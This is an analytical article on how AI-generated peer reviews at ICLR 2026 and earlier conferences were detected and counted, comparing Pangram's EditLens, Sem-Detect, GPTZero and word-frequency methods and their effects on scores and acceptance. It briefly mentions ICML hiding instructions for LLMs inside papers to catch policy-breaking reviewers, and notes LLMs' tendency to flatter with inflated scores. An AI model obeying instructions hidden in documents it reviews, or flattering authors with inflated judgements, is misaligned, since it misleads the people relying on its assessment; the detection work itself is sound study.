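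Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would prefer conferences to decide in advance how many false accusations they will tolerate, collect disclosures and logs from approved tools, and let accused reviewers contest a finding. Organisers can also look for evidence other than writing style, as ICML did when it hid instructions for LLMs in papers.

### The dispute of 2026

The argument about Pangram grew much more heated in October 2026 over a work of fiction. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza had won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a story that Pangram flagged as almost entirely AI-generated. Kundizeza says the story is "entirely my work". According to The Week, Pangram currently claims to make one error in 24,000 cases.

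In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the computational linguist Emily Bender (2026) uses the case to explain what claims about a detector's accuracy mean. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, so it depends on the mix of texts in the test. A program that labeled every ICLR review human would be useless, but it would be 79% accurate if Pangram's count is right. Its false positive rate would be zero, because it would never label a human review AI-generated. Judging a detector therefore requires knowing both how often it flags human text and how often it misses AI-generated text.

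Bender complains that Pangram tends to advertise one error rate at a time. In one post on its website, Pangram reports that its detector recognised 998 of 1,000 texts from a Gemini model, and in another that it flagged none of 25,996 student essays. Bender finds the second result suspicious because a perfect score often means that something went wrong in the test, such as test texts also appearing in the training data.

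The complaint about one-sided reporting is fair, but both posts concern the same version, Pangram 4, and a program that called everything human could not have produced both results. In an outside test that measured both kinds of error, Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram produced almost no false positives but missed a great many AI-written texts, which partly supports Bender.

In *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, Jack Whitcomb (2026) defends the detector against the related charge that it is biased against African writers. He cites a test in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles the Pan African Review published before 2024, but a sharply rising share of later ones. If the detector were biased against the style, it should have flagged the older articles too. But those articles may have been in Pangram's training data as examples of human writing, an objection Whitcomb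 also discusses. Only Pangram can resolve this doubt, which also applies to most tests that use old published texts, including the abstracts from 2009 to 2018.

Even if Pangram flags only one in 24,000 human texts, that rate alone doesn't give the chance that a flagged text is human, which also depends on how many writers used AI. If a prize received only entries written without AI, every flag would be wrong, however rare flags were. A wrongly flagged writer also has little to offer in reply. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a ghostwriter, Sally McGraw, whose writing sample was flagged by several detectors. McGraw could only assure the prospective client that it was original, and let the job go.

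The essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) raises a different objection in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken, But I Would Say That It's Brittle*. A reader had accused deBoer of using AI to write a section of about 300 words in an old essay, and Pangram labelled that section 100% AI-written with high confidence. But when given the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, Pangram labelled it 100% human-written, also with high confidence. When deBoer cut the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those human-written too. DeBoer could also get Pangram to label AI-generated passages human-written by placing them inside human text.

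Aerts's account of the detector, published two days earlier, explains some of this. Pangram places a text on a kind of map of writing styles. It can place longer texts more precisely, which is why it requires a minimum number of words, and it is more likely to misplace a short extract. But Aerts also says that Pangram treats a text as suspect when its passages give conflicting signals. That evidently didn't happen in deBoer's case, and uncertainty about short texts doesn't justify reporting high confidence in the results.

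Testing many passages from one text also makes a false positive more likely. A 5,000-word essay contains at least 16 separate 300-word passages, and a reader looking for one that the detector flags can test them all. An error rate measured on one test per text does not account for repeated tests. Pangram ran EditLens once on each ICLR review, so nobody picked out suspicious passages, and the research version was trained on texts of 75 words or more. But many reviews are about as long as deBoer's section, and each of the 15,899 labels is based on a single short text.

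## Other counts of AI-generated reviews at ICLR

Researchers cannot ask ICLR's anonymous reviewers whether Pangram's labels are right, so they have compared the labels with authors' complaints and with the output of a second detector, which considers a review's points as well as its wording. The complaints support the labels, but the second detector finds only about a fifth as many AI-generated reviews as Pangram does.

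### What the authors' accusations show

Baumann and colleagues tested Pangram's labels against the 58 accusations they had found among 159,775 author comments. Pangram had labelled 50 of the accused reviews fully AI-generated, 2 fully human and 6 something in between. If the papers' authors had accused reviews at random, only about 12 of the 58 would have been labelled fully AI-generated. The eight accusations against reviews without that label were also the weakest, since those authors voiced only a vague suspicion.

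The invented references that some of the other authors pointed out are an especially useful check on EditLens because it does not look up citations. When an author finds a fake reference in a review that EditLens also flags, there are two different kinds of evidence that AI generated the review.

Other accusations are less independent of Pangram's labels, because once Pangram had published them, authors could look up a review before complaining about it. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a paper that its authors withdrew after two very negative reviews, and cites Pangram's labels as evidence that an LLM had written both. Accusations prompted by a label cannot be used to confirm it. Accusations made before the labels came out would be a better test of their accuracy, though there would be even fewer of them.

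The accused reviews are also unusual, because authors notice the blatant cases and have more reason to complain about a harsh review than a kind one. If all 58 accusations were correct, Pangram's sensitivity would be 86% (about 75% to 93%, given the small sample), but only for reviews that someone already suspected were AI-generated.

The check is least informative about polished reviews. If a reviewer wrote a careful assessment and had an LLM rewrite it, the paper's author and the detector could both mistake it for an AI-generated review because they would be reacting to the same wording. The accusations are therefore good evidence that Pangram's top label identifies text an LLM wrote, but weak evidence that the LLM also did the reviewing.

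### How Sem-Detect compares the points in a review

*Sem-Detect* presents a detector of the same name, meant to distinguish reviews generated by an LLM from reviews that a person wrote and an LLM polished. It relies on the observation that different LLMs tend to raise the same points about a paper, while people raise more varied ones. Polishing a person's review with an LLM changes the wording but should leave the points the same.

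Yu, Luo and colleagues had already tried a simpler version in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2024). They had an LLM review the paper and measured how similar the suspect review was to this "anchor" review. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of human reviews, the method found 97% of GPT-4o reviews, while a commercial detector found 59%. But their method compared whole reviews, so it could not show which points matched.

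Sem-Detect works point by point:

1. An LLM splits the review into separate claims. Sem-Detect keeps the judgements, suggestions and questions for comparison and sets aside those that merely describe the paper.
2. Other LLMs write three reviews of the same paper, with the same overall score as the review under test.
3. Sem-Detect uses an embedding model to find the closest match for each claim among the claims in the three AI reviews.
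4. A classifier combines five measures based on the claims with four based on the wording, such as how predictable the words are to a language model. It then labels the review human, LLM-refined or AI-generated.

In one example, an AI-generated review of a reinforcement learning paper warned that the method might not work for large policies because its inputs grow with the number of parameters. A different LLM's review raised the same concern. The first review's claims had an average similarity of 0.83 to their closest matches, compared with 0.64 for the paper's human reviews.

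The researchers trained and tested Sem-Detect on reviews of 800 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. They had four LLMs write new reviews of these papers and told them to refine the human reviews without changing the content. In the test, Sem-Detect correctly identified 91% of the AI-generated reviews and 92% of the refined ones. It mislabelled under 1% of the human reviews as AI-generated, but 35% as refined.

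Sem-Detect still depends heavily on wording. A version that used only the claims did much worse than one that used only the wording, and the combination did best. Saha and colleagues also doubt that claims can be relied on. They compared reviews with 45 AI-generated reviews of the same paper and found clear differences on average, but so much overlap that they considered the method unreliable for individual reviews.

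### Two very different counts

The Sem-Detect researchers ran their detector on reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers and compared its labels with those Pangram had published.

| Label | Sem-Detect | EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 5% | 24% |
| LLM-refined or AI-edited | 61% | 32% |
| Human | 34% | 44% |

Part of the gap may be due to reviews that Sem-Detect missed. When the researchers tested it on reviews from LLMs it had not been trained on, it found only 67% of the AI-generated ones, and 65% when the prompts were new as well. None of the four LLMs used in training came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so many ICLR reviewers may have used a model that Sem-Detect was not trained on. But if it found 65% of the AI-generated reviews and flagged no others, the true share would still be only about 8%. A true share of 24% would mean that it missed nearly four out of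 five.

Suppose instead that Sem-Detect's 5% is correct. If EditLens finds 95% of AI-generated reviews, these account for 4.75 percentage points of its 24%. The other 19.25 points must be mistakes. EditLens almost never puts purely human text in its top category, as the test on the 2022 reviews showed, so nearly all the mistakes would be refined reviews:

19.25 / 61 = 32%

So EditLens would have to mislabel about 30% of the refined reviews in this sample. If Sem-Detect overcounts refined reviews as much as it did in its own test, the rate would be nearer 40%, because fewer refined reviews would have to account for the same 19 points.

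Whether a 30% error rate is plausible for a detector that did so well in other tests depends on what the LLM did to the reviews. Saha and colleagues ran Pangram 3.0, a commercial version of EditLens, on reviews they had produced in various ways, using human reviews and papers from before ChatGPT.

| How the review was produced | Share Pangram labelled "AI" |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | 0% |
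| A person wrote it and an LLM only polished it | 3% |
| A person wrote it and an LLM added content while polishing | about 20% |
| An LLM expanded a person's main points, with the paper to hand | 93% |
| An LLM wrote it from the paper and reviewing instructions | 97–99% |

Reviewers can submit the additions in the third row by accident, believing that the LLM only corrected the English. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs asked to polish a review sometimes added new criticisms, especially if the prompt included the paper, did not tell the LLM to preserve the content, or set a word limit above the length of the draft, which the LLMs tended to treat as a target.

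If all the refined reviews at ICLR had only been polished, EditLens would have mislabelled about 3% of them, and Sem-Detect's 5% could not be right. But if an LLM had polished two thirds of them and expanded a reviewer's notes to produce the other third, EditLens's expected error rate would be (2 × 3 + 93) / 3 = 33%, almost exactly the rate needed for Sem-Detect's 5% to be right.

On these assumptions, about 20% of all reviews in the sample would be expanded notes. The total share of AI-generated reviews is about 25% if these are included, as EditLens finds, or 5% if they count as human reviews with LLM help, as Sem-Detect finds. Both detectors could therefore be making few mistakes by their own definitions.

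Nobody knows how many ICLR reviewers gave an LLM their notes to expand, and the researchers did not test Sem-Detect on reviews written this way. When they replaced some of the claims in human reviews with claims from AI reviews, Sem-Detect rarely labelled the result AI-generated until about three quarters of the replaceable claims came from the AI. This suggests that it tolerates a lot of AI content, but the writing style of these mixtures was still mostly human. Expanded notes would also have an LLM's style. A classifier that Saha and colleagues trained on similarity to AI reviews grouped about 90% of expanded notes with AI-generated reviews, so Sem-Detect might do the same.

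EditLens gave the same label to about 70% of the reviews that Sem-Detect labelled either AI-generated or human. Since Sem-Detect labelled so few AI-generated, EditLens must also have given a different label to at least a fifth of the reviews that Sem-Detect labelled human. Some of those differences will be errors by one detector or the other.

Still, both detectors separate the clear cases well. In a test that excluded refined reviews, an open version of EditLens found 96% of the AI-generated reviews when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the human ones. The dispute over ICLR 2026 is therefore mainly about where heavy editing ends and generation begins. The 21% figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews worded mostly by an LLM, but it is much less certain as an estimate of how many reviewers left the assessment to an LLM.

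ICLR's organisers ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated, but ICLR's retrospective does not include the number of these reviews.

### Estimates for earlier years

Researchers had been measuring AI use in ICLR reviews well before Pangram did. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang, Izzo and colleagues estimated how much of the text in a whole collection of reviews an LLM had substantially changed, beyond correcting spelling and grammar. They did not label individual reviews. ChatGPT uses some words, particularly certain adjectives, much more often than people do, so their frequency shows roughly how much AI text there is in the mixture:

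observed frequency = AI share × frequency in AI text + (1 − AI share) × frequency in human text

Liang and colleagues estimated from the frequency of many words that AI wrote 10.6% of the sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews. For example, if a word appears in 5% of AI-written sentences, 1% of human-written ones and 1.4% of the sentences in the collection, the AI share is 10%. Their estimates for four AI conferences ranged from 6.5% to 16.9%, with the highest for EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They found no similar change in word use in reviews for the Nature family of journals.

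*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024. It counted a whole review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave a probability below 50% that a person had written it. To correct for false positives, it subtracted the average share of reviews from before ChatGPT that GPTZero had flagged. That left 15.8%, or 4,428 reviews. Nearly half of all submissions had received at least one AI-assisted review.

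Russo Latona and colleagues call this a lower bound because they did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. This is true only if GPTZero's false positive rate was no higher in 2024 than in earlier years.

The two estimates for ICLR 2024 are compatible. If an LLM had substantially changed two thirds of the sentences in 15.8% of the reviews and none in the rest, it would have changed about 10.6% of all sentences. Many other combinations would give the same result, so this doesn't show that reviewers used LLMs in this way.

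Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and on reviews they had an LLM write, then applied it to about 1,900 ICLR reviews from each of the next four conferences. It flagged 0.1% for 2022, none for 2023, 7.3% for 2024 and 20.0% for 2025. The 2022 and 2023 reviews were written before ChatGPT came out, so the low rates for those years are good evidence that the detector rarely mistakes human reviews for AI-generated ones.

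The detector labels every review either human or AI-generated, so it is less clear how it handles cases in between, such as polished reviews. All its AI-generated training reviews came from a single DeepSeek model and a single prompt, and Shen and Wang acknowledge that it may not work as well on reviews written with ChatGPT or Gemini. They expect their figures to understate AI assistance overall.

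They also trained a version on reviews from *Nature Communications*, which covers all the sciences. This version flagged at most 2% of the reviews in each year up to 2024, and 12.3% (50 of 406) in 2025. Sampling error alone gives the 2025 figure a range of about 9% to 16%. The rise doesn't contradict Liang and colleagues, whose journal reviews all predate 2024.

The 2025 figures for ICLR and *Nature Communications* cover different periods. Reviewers for ICLR 2025 wrote their reviews in the autumn of 2024, while the journal's figure is for the 2025 calendar year. ICLR had therefore reached 20% before the journal reached 12%, and the journal lagged further behind than the matching years suggest.

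### Why the figures do not form a trend line

| Reviews | What the figure counts | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Sentences an LLM substantially changed | Word frequencies | 10.6% |
| ICLR 2024 | AI-assisted reviews | GPTZero, less earlier false positives | at least 15.8% |
| ICLR 2024 | AI-generated reviews | Detector trained on 2021 reviews | 7.3% |
| ICLR 2025 | AI-generated reviews | Same detector | 20.0% |
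| *Nature Communications*, 2025 | AI-generated reviews | Same method, trained on the journal's reviews | 12.3% |
| ICLR 2026 | Fully AI-generated reviews | EditLens | 21% |
| ICLR 2026, about 600 papers | AI-generated reviews, judged by claims and wording | Sem-Detect | 5% |
| ICML 2026 | Reviews that broke a ban on LLMs | Hidden-phrase check | about 1% |

The three figures for ICLR 2024 range from 7.3% to at least 15.8%. Comparing the lowest with Pangram's 21% suggests that AI-generated reviews nearly tripled in two years, while comparing the highest with it suggests an increase of about a third. Sem-Detect's figure is below all three, which would suggest a decline.

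The last row comes from ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), which reports 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, in which reviewers used an LLM after agreeing not to. ICML did not use an ordinary AI-text detector, and a person checked every case. The figure excludes reviewers who were allowed to use LLMs, so it is not evidence that AI-generated reviews were rarer at ICML than at ICLR.

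The rise in AI-generated reviews after ChatGPT's release is well established, because it appears when researchers apply one method to several years. Russo Latona and colleagues found it with GPTZero, Yu and colleagues with detectors they selected, and Shen and Wang with a detector they trained. It is much less clear whether the share changed between ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2026. The figures for those years, 20.0% and 21%, come from different detectors with different definitions, so their similarity is only weak evidence that the share stayed about the same. Running one detector with the same cut-offs on the reviews from both years would give a clearer answer.

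## How AI-generated reviews differed in scores, content and influence

Reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated gave papers higher scores on average than other reviews did. In Pangram's post, Emi took this as a sign that reviewers had let an LLM judge the papers for them. Studies that compare reviews of the same paper also find higher scores, but their results give good reason to doubt Emi's explanation.

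### Pangram's averages

According to Plagiarism Today's reading of Emi's chart, the average score was about 4.1 for fully human-written reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones, and it rose as AI involvement increased. ICLR's ratings go up in steps of two, so the 0.3-point gap would result if about one in seven AI-generated reviews had scored a paper one step higher.

Fully AI-generated reviews were also longer, averaging 507 words compared with 424 for all other reviews, according to Baumann and colleagues. Reviews that EditLens labelled AI-edited were about as long as human-written ones, however heavy the editing.

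Papers with more AI text received lower scores. Fully human-written papers averaged about a point more than fully AI-generated ones. Pangram's chart averages all the reviews a paper received, most of which were not AI-generated, so it doesn't show that AI reviews were hard on AI papers, as Plagiarism Today concludes. Nor does it contradict earlier research in which LLMs preferred their own writing, as Emi suggests. Testing for such a preference requires separate averages for AI-generated and human reviews of each kind of paper.

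Emi argues that if reviewers had used LLMs only to reword their own opinions, their average score should have matched everyone else's. It was higher, so Emi concludes that the opinions themselves came from the LLMs, which tend to flatter.

Reviewers who used AI might have scored papers differently from their colleagues even without it, so the difference in scores may not be entirely due to AI. In a study of earlier conferences, Liang and colleagues found more LLM text in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which suggests that hurried reviewers use LLMs more. Hurried reviewers may also prefer a safe score near the acceptance threshold, such as a 6, which is generous at a conference where the average is little above 4. The papers may differ too, for example if reviewers use LLMs more in research areas where scores are higher.

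Identical average scores also wouldn't show that reviewers came up with their own criticism. A reviewer can pick a score after skimming the abstract and have an LLM come up with the reasons. If every reviewer who used AI did this, the averages might not differ.

### Comparing reviews of the same paper

Russo Latona and colleagues controlled for differences between papers by comparing reviews of the same paper. They used the 3,357 ICLR 2024 submissions that had at least one AI-assisted review, according to GPTZero, and at least two human ones. For each submission, they compared the score from an AI-assisted review with one human score and used another human score as a rough measure of the paper's quality.

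AI-assisted reviews scored the same papers 0.14 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher in 53.4% of pairs. The gap was larger, at 0.45 points, for papers that the additional human reviewer had given the lowest possible score, but this estimate is less precise (interval 0.13 to 0.78).

The effect is about half the size of Pangram's, but the two figures are hard to compare. ICLR used a different scale in 2024, and GPTZero's category includes reviews that mix human and AI text, which would dilute any effect of fully AI-generated reviews.

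This design still can't separate the effect of the LLM from the habits of the reviewers who use it. If lenient reviewers are more likely to use AI, their reviews will be more generous than other reviews of the same paper even if the LLM has no effect. Comparing each person's reviews with and without AI would help, but ICLR's reviews are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which ones come from the same person. Random assignment solves the problem. Using it at ICML 2026, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that letting reviewers use LLMs in limited ways had almost no effect on scores or decisions.

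### From higher scores to acceptance

To find out whether the higher scores changed decisions, Russo Latona and colleagues paired papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with papers on similar subjects that had none. The papers in each pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched with one whose three human reviewers gave 5, 6 and 6. They found a match for 2,580 of 2,619 papers.

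The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged between 5 and 6. ICLR accepted 73.6% of the borderline papers that had only human reviews, so an AI-assisted review raised the rate to about 78.5%.

The overall result is plausible because the difference in scores is large enough to produce it. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, estimated how strongly ICLR's decisions in 2024 and 2025 depended on a paper's average rating. One extra point multiplied the odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) by about 28. ICLR 2024 papers had 3.8 reviews each, so an extra 0.14 points in one review raises the average by 0.037, and

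28^0.037 ≈ 1.13

That is a 13% increase in the odds, close to the 13.8% that Russo Latona and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since their estimate has a wide margin of error, but it means the increase can be explained without assuming that the polished prose of AI-assisted reviews persuaded area chairs.

The borderline result is less certain. It amounts to a 31% increase in the odds, more than twice what the average difference in scores would produce. Russo Latona and colleagues also estimated the effect in seven score bands, which made it more likely that at least one would show a striking result by chance. And if lenient reviewers use AI more, these papers benefited from a lenient reviewer and might have done just as well if that person had not used AI.

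### Apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers

If authors and reviewers both use LLMs, AI-assisted reviews might favour AI-assisted papers. Sharma and colleagues tested this on more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method and counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if the estimated share of LLM text was above 15%. By this measure, 27% of ICLR 2025 reviews and 3% of papers were AI-assisted. Many individual labels are probably wrong because a single review contains few words to analyse, and these errors would tend to make real differences look smaller.

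These are the average ratings for ICLR 2024 and 2025:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted papers received lower ratings in both human reviews (by 0.97 points) and AI-assisted reviews (by 0.59 points). The smaller penalty in AI-assisted reviews contradicts Plagiarism Today's reading of Pangram's chart.

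AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews, and this gap was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers than for human-written ones. Adjusting for research area hardly changed the difference, but most of this apparent favouritism disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, as Russo Latona and colleagues had done. Among the 10,945 papers with both kinds of review, AI-assisted reviews scored 0.34 points higher than the others if the paper was AI-assisted and 0.24 points higher if it was not. The remaining difference of about 0.1 points could be due to chance (p = 0.058, one-sided test).

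Sharma and colleagues attribute the larger gap for AI-assisted papers to the papers' quality. More of these papers were weak, and AI-assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers of every kind. To measure quality, the researchers set aside one human review of each paper and used its score. When that score was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews, but for good papers there was almost no difference. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

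This probably accounts for most of the apparent favouritism, but the study can't rule out a small amount. In the comparison between papers, AI-assisted reviews still favoured AI-assisted papers of middling quality by about half a point. The comparison within papers found no significant favouritism at any level of quality, but each level had only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to detect a modest effect.

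### How much of the score came from the LLM

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers on its own. It rated nearly every paper between 6 and 7, whether people had thought it good or bad. Ratings this close together are almost useless to an area chair trying to tell which papers are better. They also inflate the scores of weak papers most, a pattern that AI-assisted reviews show to a lesser degree.

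On 480 human-written papers from ICLR 2025, GPT-4o's ratings were 1.62 points above the human ones. The AI-assisted reviews that people actually submitted were only 0.24 points higher. Suppose that some of these reviewers copied a rating like GPT-4o's and the rest scored papers as their colleagues did. The share who copied would then be

0.24 / 1.62 ≈ 15%

The ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated had scores about 0.3 points higher than those of human-written reviews. By comparison, the simulated AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues tried on 60 of that year's papers scored them roughly 2 to 3 points higher than people did. The 0.3-point gap should have been far larger if everyone who submitted a fully AI-generated review had also submitted the LLM's score.

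These calculations are rough because reviewers may have used other models or asked for tougher reviews, and an LLM can influence a reviewer's opinion without dictating the score. Even so, the higher average is weak evidence that most reviewers who used AI let it choose the rating. If those reviewers were already lenient, even fewer of them would need to have copied a score to produce that average. The average also provides no evidence about who thought of the criticisms in the text.

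The finding about compressed ratings may not apply to newer models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that GPT-5's scores for ICLR 2026 papers were also far too high, but correlated fairly well with the average human score (0.62). A reviewer who copied such a model's score would still be too generous, but would give the area chair some information about the paper's relative quality.

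Meta-reviews give another reason to doubt Emi's argument. Sharma and colleagues classified about 49% of the ICLR 2025 meta-reviews as AI-assisted. Among papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the meta-review was AI-assisted. Emi's reasoning would imply that the area chairs took their decisions from an LLM. But when Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide, it accepted only 44, while the area chairs had accepted 107. Area chairs who followed such a model would have accepted fewer papers than their colleagues. Something else must explain the higher odds, perhaps that area chairs find an LLM more useful for writing up an acceptance than for explaining a rejection.

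### Agreement with the final decisions

Sharma and colleagues also measured how often reviews matched ICLR's decisions, counting a score above 5 as accept and 5 or below as reject. Human reviews matched 77.7% of the time and AI-assisted ones 73.8%. The leniency of AI-assisted reviews explains much of the gap. Among papers that another reviewer had rated 5, more than 90% of the AI-assisted reviews that didn't match the decision had scored a rejected paper above 5. Among papers that another reviewer had rated 8, AI-assisted reviews matched the decision as often as human ones.

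Baumann and colleagues made a similar comparison for ICLR 2026, using Pangram's labels and a measure called AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Scores unrelated to the decisions would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that ranked every accepted paper above every rejected one would give 1.

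For the 8,015 papers with at least one fully AI-generated review and at least one other review, the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.822 for the average human score. "Human" here covers all reviews outside Pangram's top category, including AI-edited ones. Baumann and colleagues conclude that ratings from AI-generated reviews are less informative.

But this comparison favors the human average, which usually rests on more reviews. If the conference-wide figures (21% AI-generated, 3.9 reviews per paper) also hold for the papers that reached a decision, the 8,015 papers had about 1.4 AI-generated reviews and 2.5 others each. Averaging more reviews cancels out more of the differences between individual reviewers, which were large at ICLR, where the scores of two reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.18.

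Baumann and colleagues provide a fairer comparison in an appendix, restricted to papers with at least two reviews of each kind.

| Papers with | Number of papers | AUC, AI-generated reviews | AUC, other reviews | AUC, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of each | 8,015 | 0.710 | 0.822 | 0.884 |
| At least two of each | 1,850 | 0.751 | 0.798 | 0.879 |

The gap falls from 0.112 to 0.047, so more than half of it probably came from the unequal numbers of reviews. The rest is too large to be due to chance. The scores in AI-generated reviews were somewhat worse at predicting decisions, but the difference was much smaller than the main figures suggest.

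Even the smaller gap doesn't prove that these scores were worse judgements of the papers. A score can match the decision because it was right or because the area chair relied on it. If area chairs gave less weight to reviews that ICLR's own detectors had flagged, the scores in those reviews would predict decisions less well even if they were just as accurate.

The last column is hard to interpret for the same reason. The average score from all the reviews predicted decisions better than the average from the human reviews alone, so the AI-generated reviews either contained useful information about the papers or influenced the area chairs. The AUC can't distinguish between these explanations.

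### Similarity across papers

Critics of AI reviewing worry that LLMs will give every paper the same generic feedback. To test this, Baumann and colleagues used an embedding model to measure how similar reviews of different papers were. The average similarity was 0.486 among fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among all other reviews.

AI-generated reviews were more similar to each other than other reviews were, by 0.29 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a small difference. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-generated reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The result is highly statistically significant, but even a trivial difference would be with this much data, since 15,899 reviews form over 126 million pairs.

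Length also explains part of the difference. When Baumann and colleagues compared only reviews of 261 to 672 words, the difference fell to 0.14 standard deviations, or about 54% of random pairs. It rose to 0.35 when they kept reviews of all lengths but looked only at the sections on weaknesses and questions, so standard phrases in the summaries are not the cause. The difference appeared in all 21 research areas, though it was close to zero in causal reasoning.

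Some extra similarity is expected, because EditLens picks out reviews with an LLM's writing style and the embeddings partly reflect style. Reviews can sound alike and still raise different objections. Baumann and colleagues also looked for stock phrases in samples of 2,000 reviews. The most common one, "this paper addresses the problem of", appeared in only 0.8% of the AI-generated reviews, and the most common phrases in the other reviews appeared in 0.5%. Phrases were repeated far more often in the reviews they simulated, which all used one prompt.

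This is weak evidence that AI-generated reviews made ICLR's feedback more uniform. The comparison group includes AI-edited reviews, so the difference between AI-generated and purely human reviews may be somewhat larger than measured.

### What the reviews talked about

Emi describes AI-generated reviews as wordy and shallow. Typical signs include bold headings of two or three words and requests for a larger test set or for ablations (experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes) that closely resemble those already in the paper. Authors then have to spend time answering questions that don't matter. These are Emi's impressions from reading the reviews. Pangram measured the reviews' length but not their usefulness, and a longer review may make more points.

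In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to sort review sentences by topic, such as originality, soundness or clarity. They compared 9,775 apparently AI-assisted reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 with the same number from ICLR 2023, whose reviews predate ChatGPT. The AI-assisted reviews spent more of their text summarising the paper and less on its originality and clarity. NeurIPS reviews showed little change, and the AI-assisted ones spent slightly less of their text on summary.

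A decline in comments on originality would be a loss. Conferences ask experts to review largely because judging whether an idea is new requires knowledge of the field. A summary is less useful to authors, who already know what their paper says.

Wu and colleagues compared reviews from different years, but the review form had changed between those years as well as AI use. The ICLR 2023 form had a separate field for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, which the 2024 form dropped. Reviewers would probably have written less about originality and clarity after that even if nobody had used an LLM. Comparing AI-assisted reviews with others from the same year would avoid this problem.

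*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that LLMs pay less attention to originality. GPT-5-mini reviewed 1,441 papers and stressed empirical rigour and technical details, while human reviewers of the same papers stressed novelty and clear presentation. However, GPT-5-mini wrote its reviews alone, and a person using an LLM can add a paragraph on originality.

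Wu and colleagues also conclude that LLM assistance has little influence on scores, which seems to contradict Russo Latona and colleagues. Wu and colleagues base this on their finding that how often a review mentions a topic is almost unrelated to the review's score. But they calculated this only for AI-assisted reviews, so it doesn't show whether the same reviewers would have scored the papers differently without AI.

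### The paper withdrawn after two harsh reviews

The paper that its authors withdrew after two very negative reviews seems to contradict all these averages, because Pangram labelled both fully AI-generated. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* calls the paper promising and presents the case as an example of real harm. The post also mentions earlier analyses by research community members that found AI-generated reviews harsher than human ones, the opposite of Pangram's result.

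An average score of 4.4 is consistent with many harsh reviews. If 20% of AI-generated reviews gave a 2, 45% a 4, 30% a 6 and 5% an 8, the average would be 4.4, and over 3,000 of the 15,899 reviews would have given a 2. Russo Latona and colleagues' result also implies that harsh AI-assisted reviews are common. When an AI-assisted and a human review of the same paper disagreed, the AI-assisted review was harsher in 46.6% of pairs.

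Two harsh AI-generated reviews of one paper are not surprising. At least 1,850 papers had two or more AI-generated reviews. If one in five such reviews gave a score of 2, and the scores were independent, two reviews of the same paper would both give a 2 in 4% of cases, or for about 74 papers. The real number is probably higher, because reviewers of a weak paper tend to agree somewhat and the 1,850 papers exclude withdrawn ones, which had the lowest scores.

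LLMs tend to flatter, but one could still write a harsh review for several reasons. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's ratings depended heavily on the reviewer's instructions, so a reviewer who asks for a severe review can get one. A reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper can have an LLM write up the reasons. The LLM may also misread the paper, or the paper may be bad.

Pangram's label cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and it doesn't show that the criticisms were wrong. Someone who knows the field would have to check them against the paper. The authors withdrew the paper before an area chair could weigh the reviews, so there is no decision to compare them with. If both reviewers had pasted the paper into the same chatbot, their reviews would have looked like two experts independently finding the same faults but been closer to one opinion counted twice.

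## What ICLR did about AI-generated reviews

On 19 November 2025, the day after Pangram published its count, ICLR asked authors who had received reviews with many false claims or invented references to send the evidence to the area chair and senior area chair in a confidential message. The organisers promised to punish the reviewers responsible, but the action they later reported was milder than they had promised.

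### Promises in November, an account in March

The organisers planned to use detectors only to sort cases. Area chairs and senior area chairs would then look for specific faults, such as a misrepresentation of the paper. The organisers planned to finish within one to two weeks and then publish an update. But the data leak came eight days later, and ICLR did not blog about the subject again until its retrospective of 31 March 2026.

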